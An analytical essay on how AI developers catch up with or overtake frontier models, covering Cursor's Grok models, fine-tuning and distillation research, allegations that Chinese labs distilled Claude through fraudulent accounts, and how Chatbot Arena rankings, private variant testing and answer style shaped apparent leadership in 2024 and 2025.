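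The partnership's first model was Grok 4.5, released in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes it as the first model Cursor had built for more than software engineering. *Model Drop*, a newsletter by handyai, reports that it scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, fourth behind Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The newsletter also reports that Cursor left its private test, CursorBench, out of the launch figures because a copy of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data. A company can therefore train on its own private test by mistake, even if other companies have no access to it.

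SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). The next jointly trained models continued in the same direction, and Cursor describes Grok 4.7 as having a larger base than Grok 4.6. Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor's product page still features Composer 2.5.

Cursor, which had perhaps the most successful fine-tune of another company's model in early 2026, moved to its own base once it had the chips. SpaceX had its own reasons for wanting Cursor to work on Grok, so the move is weaker evidence than it seems that fine-tuning had reached its limit. But the Composer 2 report had already suggested that the model was smaller than closed models of similar ability, and that its design could be improved considerably. A company that fine-tunes someone else's finished base can't change its design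 much.

### Earlier claims and broader rankings

Outsiders had claimed to beat the frontier with fine-tuned models before. In October 2024 NVIDIA released Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, made by applying RL to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A second model, trained on people's preferences between answers, supplied the reward. NVIDIA reported a score of 85.0 on Arena Hard, compared with 79.3 for GPT-4o. It also reported that its model led clearly on MT-Bench, another test of general requests, and by 0.1 points on AlpacaEval 2.

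All three tests use an AI judge to score answers, and such judges can favour long or neatly formatted ones. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, the model ranked ninth later that month, according to NVIDIA's model card. It fell to 26th after an adjustment for length and formatting. NVIDIA had made an existing model's answers more appealing, which is valuable in a chatbot, but much of the improvement seems to have been in style.

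Matt Shumer, the head of a small American company called HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B in September 2024 as the best open model in the world. He said he had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to notice and correct its own mistakes, and he published scores above GPT-4o's on several tests. Artificial Analysis then tested the published weights on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found they did worse than the unmodified Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, but later versions didn't reproduce all the results he had claimed.

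Outside coding, the more convincing successes have been on narrow tasks. In 2025 the American startup OpenPipe used RL to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching an email inbox. In OpenPipe's tests the model was more accurate than OpenAI's o3 and far cheaper to run. The task suited RL because it was always the same, the tools were simple and OpenPipe could check the answers.

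No outsider's fine-tune is known to have led a broad index that includes closed models. Companies like Cursor have little reason to try, since they want a model for one kind of customer. Sanger said of Composer 2, "It won't help you do your taxes." To lead overall, a company would have to improve a model across dozens of fields in which the original developer had already done extensive post-training, and that developer could then release its own update.

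NVIDIA came closest, with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B in April 2025. It made the model by shrinking and retraining Llama 3.1 405B, and Artificial Analysis ranked it the most capable open model that month, above DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA trained it to imitate R1's answers, then improved it further with RL. It scored 76.0% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1.

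## Training on a rival model's answers

NVIDIA distilled DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) into Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra (the student) by training the student on the teacher's answers. R1 is open-weight, so NVIDIA could run it on its own machines. A developer who wants to train a model on answers from Claude or GPT has to buy them through a service, and gets much less information with each answer.

### What an outsider can buy

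The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards answers that look wrong or badly formatted, and trains the student on the rest. At each position in an answer, the teacher gives a probability to every token that could come next. A developer who has those probabilities can train the student to match all of them. If T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and S(v) is the student's, the loss at one position is

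full-probability loss = −Σᵥ T(v) × log S(v)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A developer who has only the text uses the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, as in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026):

text-only loss = −log S(w)

Here w is the token that the teacher wrote. Suppose a teacher solving an equation gives 50% to "factor" as the next word, 40% to "substitute" and 10% to "guess", while the student gives them 20%, 20% and 60%. The full-probability loss is 1.50, and reducing it moves all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the teacher writes "factor", the text-only loss is 1.61, and the text doesn't show that "substitute" was almost as likely. One time in ten the teacher writes "guess", and training on that text raises the student's probability for "guess", which is already too high.

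If the teacher answered from this point thousands of times, the text-only losses would also average 1.50, and the student would learn the same thing. But long answers almost never pass through the same point twice, so text-only training loses the teacher's weighting of the alternatives, and the developer needs far more text to make up for it.

Some paid services return probabilities, but typically for at most 20 tokens at each position, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). The standard full-probability methods also need a teacher and student that share a vocabulary (*Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, 2026). Learning from an open teacher can make pretraining much cheaper. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters learned from the full probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter model and were competitive with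 other small models that cost two to ten times as much to pretrain. This comparison leaves out the cost of pretraining the teacher.

Text-only training also gives the student no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A student that departs from the teacher's path at one token in a thousand would depart at least once in more than 99% of 5,000-token answers. Many departures are harmless, but a bad one puts the student in a situation that the training text never covered. One remedy is to select teacher answers that the student could plausibly have written itself. Another is to train the student on its own attempts. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that consulted a text-only teacher during practice and then learned from its own attempts later succeeded on 59.8% of tasks without help, compared with 55.4% for a version that copied the consulted answers.

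### The style of ChatGPT without its knowledge

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this claim by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge and coding, and sometimes did worse.

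The results on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, include one exception:

| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed about two-thirds of the gap for the larger model. Training on the broad data mostly changed the model's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also did so 13% of the time before this training and 81% after, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. Crowd workers often couldn't tell that a confident, tidy answer was wrong.

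Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of imitating closed ones. They fine-tuned on about a thousand times less data than pretraining uses, and thought it unreasonable to expect so little text to supply the knowledge the base models lacked.

### Learning from written-out reasoning

DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025. It fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, and applied no RL to them. For comparison, it also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for both:

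| Test | Qwen 32B, RL only | Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500, older competition problems | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |

The distilled model also scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 57.2% against 40.2% for direct RL. RL works poorly when a model rarely finds a good solution on its own, and DeepSeek's early RL experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model produced no meaningful gains on AIME. A Qwen model of about that size scored 55.5% after distillation. However, someone must first pay for the teacher's RL, and direct RL sometimes comes closer to matching distillation. Across DeepSeek's four tests, distillation averaged 71.6 and RL averaged 58.5. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports a similar comparison by the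 French company Mistral, in which distillation scored 60.7 and RL scored 58.9.

These gains can be narrow. DeepSeek's smallest student model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. But it scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%, and about half of GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench.

Days after R1's release, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a mostly Stanford group, showed that fine-tuning can work with little data. The group chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions, collected a Gemini model's reasoning and answer for each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them for 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and reached 56.7% when they made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The Gemini model scored 60.0%, a difference of one problem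 on the 30-problem test.

The choice of questions mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 random questions worked much worse than training on the chosen 1,000, and using the full pool of 59,000 brought no substantial gain. Only 53.6% of the chosen answers were correct, and so few examples with so many errors can't have taught Qwen much new mathematics. They more likely taught it to reason at length and check its work, using mathematics it had learned in pretraining. Much of what short RL runs do for small models seems similar.

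### Why the results changed

The student models of 2025 started from much stronger bases than LLaMA and learned from pages of worked reasoning instead of short chat answers. Gudibande and colleagues' tests included factual recall, while DeepSeek and the s1 group mostly tested mathematics, science and code. DeepSeek's training examples also concentrated on reasoning, which resembles the narrow imitation that had already worked in 2023. None of the 2025 scores contradicts the earlier finding that a modest amount of imitation adds little factual knowledge.

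Later experiments, reported in *The Distillation Game* (2026), separated the effect of the reasoning from that of the answers by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on the same kind of question with and without a frontier model's reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the score rose from 0.8% to 3.4% with answers alone, and to 52–55% with reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Some of this gain may be formatting, since a starting score below 1% suggests that the model wasn't answering in the required form before fine-tuning. On the harder MATH problems, the model scored 11.3% with answers alone and 12.1–16.3% with reasoning.

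Agents also benefit from training on the teacher's reasoning. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model succeeded on 41.5% of web-browsing tasks after training on a teacher's complete record, and on 33.6% when the reasoning was left out of that record. Training on reasoning cut off after 250 characters was worse than training on none, with a success rate of 26.8%.

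These results explain why closed developers hide their models' reasoning. The s1 group got its data from Google's Gemini service, which displayed the full reasoning at the time but later stopped. Summaries still help a student model, but less than the full reasoning does.

Training on a large number of a teacher model's answers doesn't guarantee that the student will gain the teacher's abilities. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares students' scores before and after distillation, which earlier studies often didn't do. It found that a teacher's reasoning doesn't necessarily improve a model that can already reason, and can make it worse. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distilled models handle slight changes to questions less well than their teachers do.

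### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues thought the teacher's abilities put a rough upper limit on an imitator's. That is reasonable if the student copies one teacher, nobody removes the wrong answers and no other training follows. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found such a limit in models with under 1 billion parameters that learned to summarise articles. Students of a reasoning teacher scored 75.1 for quality, while students of a same-sized teacher without reasoning scored 56.9, no better than the untrained model. But the reasoning teacher's students wrote less faithful summaries of short articles.

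Filtering a teacher model's answers can let a student model surpass the teacher, because it adds information about which answers are correct. Suppose the teacher solves each problem in a collection 40% of the time. If a developer samples eight answers to each problem and keeps a correct one whenever there is one, the developer will have correct solutions to about 98% of the problems. A student that learned well from these could beat the teacher's 40% on similar problems. The developer needs a reliable way to check answers, which is easy in mathematics and much harder for essays.

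A student model with several teachers can outscore each of them overall without being the best in any one subject. If one teacher scores 80 in mathematics and 50 in coding, and another scores the reverse, both average 65. A student that scores 75 in each subject has a higher average than either teacher. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to imitate nine teachers, each a specialist version of Kimi K3 itself.

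RL after distillation is the most direct way for a student model to surpass its teacher, since the student then learns from its own successes. DeepSeek expected RL to improve its small distilled models substantially but left the experiment to others. Nemotron Ultra, which had RL after imitating R1, beat R1 on GPQA Diamond, which shows that R1's scores were not an upper limit for its students. That is only one test, and Nemotron's Llama base may explain part of the result.

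A model that beats its teacher can still trail the frontier, because a lab can only copy a model it can already use, and then needs time for its own training. Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* (August 2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 probably came out too early to have learned anything from Claude Fable 5. A lab that takes several months to turn a teacher's answers into a finished model also has to beat the teacher's successor to overtake the frontier.

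### The allegations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using the model to train competitors. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Most of the requests concerned reasoning, coding and tool use. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others had it grade answers, and those grades could serve as rewards for RL.

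Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are specific evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers, but weaker evidence for Anthropic's further claim that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, because Anthropic couldn't see what they did with the data. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

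The US government also made this accusation. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote to federal agencies about "industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies list the models that each company targeted. They accuse Z.ai of collecting billions of tokens of output from two American models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, by mid-2026. They also object that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

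The agencies make a stronger claim than Anthropic about how much distillation matters. They call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop, and infer this largely from the scale of the collection. They are more cautious about the Chinese state's involvement, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

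A spokesman for the Chinese embassy, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A US official told Reuters that Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique at a July meeting with US officials in Chengdu. According to the official, the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. AsiaOne published the Reuters investigation as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

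The regulators are right about distillation itself. It isn't illegal in itself, and Anthropic describes it as widely used and legitimate when a laboratory distils its own models. American companies such as Cursor and Cognition have also built on Chinese models, but they used weights that the developers chose to publish. Fake accounts and disguised traffic are harder to defend as standard practice, and the Chinese replies reported so far don't address them.

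### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation has become common in Chinese industry. But many of the projects involve small models for particular jobs, so the documents provide little evidence about what makes a frontier model like Kimi K3 good.

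Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of quantity. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each exchange. The same assumption gives these totals for each company:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
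| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |

Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible. The other two amounts could meaningfully improve post-training, since the entire supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had about 20 billion tokens. But the totals exclude other American models and any Claude use that Anthropic didn't detect, and they don't indicate how much of the text remained after filtering.

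Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese laboratories' post-training, but in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* he says it probably explains a large part of how open models keep pace. These views are easier to reconcile if distillation mainly helps a model get started in a new field. In his August post, he describes it as a source of examples for supervised fine-tuning, followed by a long process of filtering and RL. He also notes that open developers often find the strongest model isn't the best teacher, so a developer trying to catch up may not need access to frontier models.

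*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the strongest case that distillation contributes only a small share of the gains. It argues that the largest gains come from RL, which trains a model on its own attempts and depends on good tasks and reliable scoring. Chinese laboratories could replace the starting examples by hiring experts, as American ones do, or by keeping the best of their own models' answers. The post cites R1-Zero as proof that a model can learn to reason without a teacher model's examples. R1-Zero's base model had OpenAI answers in its pretraining data, which weakens this evidence slightly, but those answers were on the open web, so blocking accounts wouldn't have removed them.

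Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that if American companies cut off access, some labs would suffer a temporary setback, and small independent companies would be hurt more than large ones with plenty of their own data. This seems more plausible than a collapse, because the leading Chinese developers now do so much RL themselves.

A proper estimate would need an experiment that only the developers can run. They would train the same base model twice, once with the rival's answers and once with the best replacement data they could have obtained for the same money and time, and then give both versions the same RL. Without replacement data, the comparison would overstate the importance of the rival's answers. If the version trained on the replacement data scored 3 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, distillation would account for about two and a half months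 of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

Outsiders have cruder tools. They could watch whether the lag grows after a company loses access to the rival model, although new chips or a new base model could easily hide the effect. They can also test a finished model for traces of a particular teacher. The method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) was right in 83% of cases with unseen students, but in only 61% with unseen teachers. A correct result shows that a student learned from a certain teacher, but not how many points it gained by doing so.

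## Changes at the top of the rankings in 2024 and 2025

Many claims in 2024 and 2025 that one developer had overtaken another rested on a single website, Chatbot Arena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in spring 2023, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models chosen by the site, and votes for the better answer, calls it a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026), so visitors can't simply vote for a company they like.

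### From votes to ratings

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site turns votes into ratings. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. On the site's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

CAISI's formula for models and tasks has the same form, but uses a task's difficulty in place of an opponent's rating. The site fits all the ratings together, as Epoch does for its index, so it can compare models that have never been matched against each other if they share some opponents.

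The investor Tunguz (2026) notes that a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. With a 20-point lead, it can expect to win 52.9% of the votes that pick a winner (1/(1 + 10^(−20/400)) = 0.529). The two models would need about 1,160 head-to-head votes before the usual 95% margin of error became smaller than the leader's margin over 50%.

Because of this uncertainty, the site lets models share a rank. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the ranking from 25 June 2025, lists four models with scores from 1,422 to 1,428 as joint third. In July 2025 the site began giving more weight to votes on models that appear less often. This widened the margins of error and produced more ties, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

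The votes also tend to come from short conversations. Chiang and colleagues analysed about 240,000 votes cast up to January 2024 and found that the average conversation had 1.3 turns and the average answer was 269 tokens long. A model could be much better at a day of programming without gaining many votes in conversations like these.

### Who led, and when

Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place from May 2023 until 26 March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed them (ForkLog, 2024). Willison (2024) observed that it had taken a year for anyone else to catch up with GPT-4. After that, the leader changed much more often.

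The table below lists dates when a model took the lead or was recorded as leading. The sources for August 2024 are OODA Loop and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates for November 2024 and March 2025. The spring and summer 2025 entries come from a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face and another from Cherry AI. The remaining entries combine the leaderboard site's changelog with charts in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Some short leads are probably missing.

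| Date | Leader | Developer | Score or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Versions of GPT-4 | OpenAI | Led for over ten months |
| 26 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | |
| End of July 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1,286 |
| 1 August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (0801) | Google | 1,300, 14 points ahead |
| 14 August 2024 | ChatGPT-4o (0808) | OpenAI | 1,314, 17 points ahead |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | After adjustment for style |
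| 14 November 2024 | Gemini Exp 1114 | Google | |
| 20 November 2024 | ChatGPT-4o (1120) | OpenAI | |
| 21 November 2024 | Gemini Exp 1121 | Google | |
| 4 March 2025 | GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | OpenAI and xAI | Both reached the top on the same day |
| Early April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1,440 |
| 25 June 2025 | A Google model | Google | 1,477, 49 points above OpenAI's best |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | After adjustment for style |
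| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Joined a day after xAI's Grok 4.1 |

Every leader in the table is a closed American model. The leads were small. In both August 2024 changes, the new leader was ahead by fewer than 20 points, so it would have won about 52 of every 100 decisive votes against the old one.

### How close Chinese and open models came

In October 2024 Yi-Lightning, from the Chinese startup 01.AI, reached sixth place. DeepSeek-R1 came much closer to the top a few months later. Stanford HAI's 2026 report gives these gaps, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts them into votes:

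| Date | Leading model | Follower | Gap in points | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B (open) | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Best closed model | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 7 | 51% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 (Chinese, open) | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (Chinese) | 39 | 56% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 (Chinese, open) | 49 | 57% |

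The open model behind the near tie in August 2024 was Llama, from the American company Meta. By February 2025, the best open model was also the best Chinese model.

Stanford HAI mostly reports these gaps as percentages, which are harder to interpret. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the American lead over China at 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70% in February 2025, and the closed models' lead over open ones at 8.04% and 1.70%. Each percentage is the gap divided by the follower's score, so it depends on the zero point of the Arena scale, which is arbitrary. According to *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, LMArena compares scores over time by fixing one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and placing the others relative to it. If LMArena had chosen 114 instead, the same votes would have given an American lead of 8.4% in March 2026 instead of 2.7%.

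The two reports also give different results for February 2025. The earlier one puts a Google model first with 1,385 points and the best Chinese model, R1, at 1,362, a gap of 23. The later one puts o1 first, 5 points ahead of R1. Most of the difference probably comes from an adjustment for answer style, which the later report applies throughout. Visitors would hardly have noticed a gap of either size, but the choice of statistical method affected which model ranked first.

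R1's successor didn't get as close to the leader. In Cherry AI's copy of the ranking from June 2025, a DeepSeek model is joint third with 1,424 points, 53 behind Google's top model. With that gap, Google's model would be expected to win 58% of decisive votes between the two.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 joined the text ranking on 17 July 2025, followed by a large open Qwen3 model from Alibaba on 1 August and a preview of the closed Qwen3-Max on 8 September. In Stanford HAI's charts, the August Qwen model is both the best open model and the best Chinese model for part of that year. The 2026 report also says that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, but the American model is ahead on both dates for which it gives scores. The report variously describes R1 as having trailed, matched and surpassed the leader, and "matched" is the fairest description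 of a 5-point gap.

### How the lead can change when the lag doesn't

First place in the rankings is a poor guide to whether followers caught up and then fell behind again. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why.

Suppose a leading laboratory improves at a steady rate but releases a model only every T days. A follower is always L days behind the laboratory's trend and publishes its improvements immediately. On the day of a release, the follower is L days of progress behind. The leader's public model then stays the same while the follower keeps improving, so after L days the follower draws level. It is in first place from then until the next release:

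share of time in first place = (T − L) / T, or zero if T is less than L

Let L be 90 days. SemiAnalysis provides realistic values for T, because it measured the average interval between frontier releases in three successive periods since 2022. To express the gaps in points, assume that the frontier gains half a point a day. This is close to the rate on Arena, which reports that the average score of its top five models rose from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500 in almost three years.

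| Days between the leader's releases | Follower's share of time in first place | Follower's position just before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| 213 | 58% | 62 points ahead |
| 120 | 25% | 15 points ahead |
| 51 | 0% | 20 points behind |

The follower takes 90 days to match each new release in all three cases. It loses first place only because the leader now releases its next model before the follower can overtake it. Looking only at first place would therefore give the false impression that the follower went from winning in the earliest period to being out of contention in the latest.

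Real followers also release models in steps, which shortens their leads. If the follower publishes one model 150 days into a 213-day interval, it leads for 63 days instead of 123. Competition among the leaders also shortens the follower's lead. If two equally good laboratories take turns and each release a model every 120 days, a new frontier model appears every 60 days, and a follower 90 days behind never leads.

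R1's near tie fits this pattern. In February 2025 OpenAI had announced o3 but would not release it for another two months, so R1 was competing with the older o1. Rankings can therefore change even when abilities spread no faster or slower than before. A follower could also halve its lag and still never reach first place if the leaders released models often enough.

### Private testing

Google took the lead twice in one week of November 2024, with OpenAI in front for a day in between. The time between releases can't explain this, and Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a company could do it without testing several variants at the same time. They examined about 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that some companies entered many unnamed versions of a model, saw the scores, and published only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions this way in the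 three months before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate vision ranking. Google tested 10 in the same period. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories.

The highest of several versions' scores tends to be inflated, even if all the versions are equally good. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in April 2025 had a margin of error of 8 points after 5,121 votes, which implies a standard error of about 4 points. With 3,000 votes, it would be a little over 5 points. If a company enters 27 identical copies and gets 3,000 votes on each, the highest-scoring copy will on average score about two standard errors, or roughly 11 points, too high. That is almost as large as the leads when first place changed hands in August 2024.

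Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can keep only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

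The main dispute is over the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates from simulations that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, though elsewhere it gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena replies that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena's estimate is much more convincing for the effect of luck alone, and the calculation above gives a similar result.

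New votes don't remove the advantage if the variants actually differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The two versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena considers it good if testing helps a company find the version people prefer, which is reasonable for a customer choosing a chatbot. But it makes the ranking less useful for measuring who has caught up, because a company with 27 attempts will usually place higher than an equally capable one with one attempt.

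LMArena also denies any favouritism. It says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Cohere is a Canadian AI company that employs several of the critics, including Singh, and competes in the ranking. Since September 2025 the site has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. It has not accepted the critics' main demand, that it publish the score of every private variant.

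### Unequal data

Each vote also gives the developer a real user's prompt, which can be useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, while no model from the startup Reka took part in more than 3.3%.

LMArena answers that open models account for 40.9% of the votes. This is close to Singh and colleagues' total of 38.6%, which includes 8.9% for 41 models with open training data and code that they count separately. LMArena also acknowledges that it shows some models more often than others. It explains in *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025) that visitors want frequent access to the best models and that new models need votes quickly. Both reasons are sensible, but the practice still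 gives the most data to the companies already in front.

Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by fine-tuning a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard went from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, and LMArena points out that no human voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models need not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, so the 112% can't be read as a gain on Arena itself. The experiment does show that training on Arena data can make a model much better at answering Arena's kind of prompt, with only limited gains on other tasks.

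### The effect of answer style

Meta took this furthest by entering a version of Llama 4 Maverick in spring 2025 that differed from the one it released. The site said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it added the released version to the ranking. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview quoted by Willison that the released version was not tuned this way and therefore ranked lower.

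Other developers can gain votes less deliberately, because people tend to prefer long and neatly formatted answers. In August 2024 LMArena introduced style control, which adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. This separates the effect of style on votes from the effect of the model's other qualities. The adjustment moved NVIDIA's Nemotron from ninth place to 26th.

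In June 2025, style control moved the DeepSeek model from joint third to sixth and xAI's from joint third to seventh, while Google's stayed first. A longer answer sometimes wins because it contains more useful information, and style control then removes credit that the model deserved. It also doesn't adjust for other ways a model can appeal to voters. LMArena later examined whether emotional language wins votes, after noticing that newer models used more of it.

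### Which changes other tests confirm

OpenAI really did lose its monopoly in March 2024. Stanford HAI's 2025 report describes Claude 3 as better than GPT-4 on nearly all the standard benchmarks, although it relies on Anthropic's announcement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is also well supported. It ranked first in April 2025 with and without style control, and SemiAnalysis counts it among the models that advanced the frontier in reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro led Arena in November 2025 and scored above every earlier model on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

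The lead changes between Google and OpenAI in November 2024 have much less support. None of the three models that took the lead that week was a successor to o1-preview, and reasoning models had held Epoch AI's record since September. GPT-4.5's lead in March 2025 holds for factual recall but not for competition mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 was far ahead.

While OpenAI and Google competed for first place in Arena's text ranking in 2025, Anthropic was making Claude the default model for coding agents, as SemiAnalysis recounts. The ranking also gave little sign of this change, one of the most important of the year, because short conversations don't test that kind of work.

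Other benchmarks do confirm that Chinese models narrowed the gap during 2024. Stanford HAI's 2025 report gives the American lead in percentage points:

| Test | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, broad knowledge | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU, questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Some of this narrowing happened because the tests had become too easy to separate the best models, but it was too large and too consistent for that to be the whole explanation. The gap on MMMU remained substantial.

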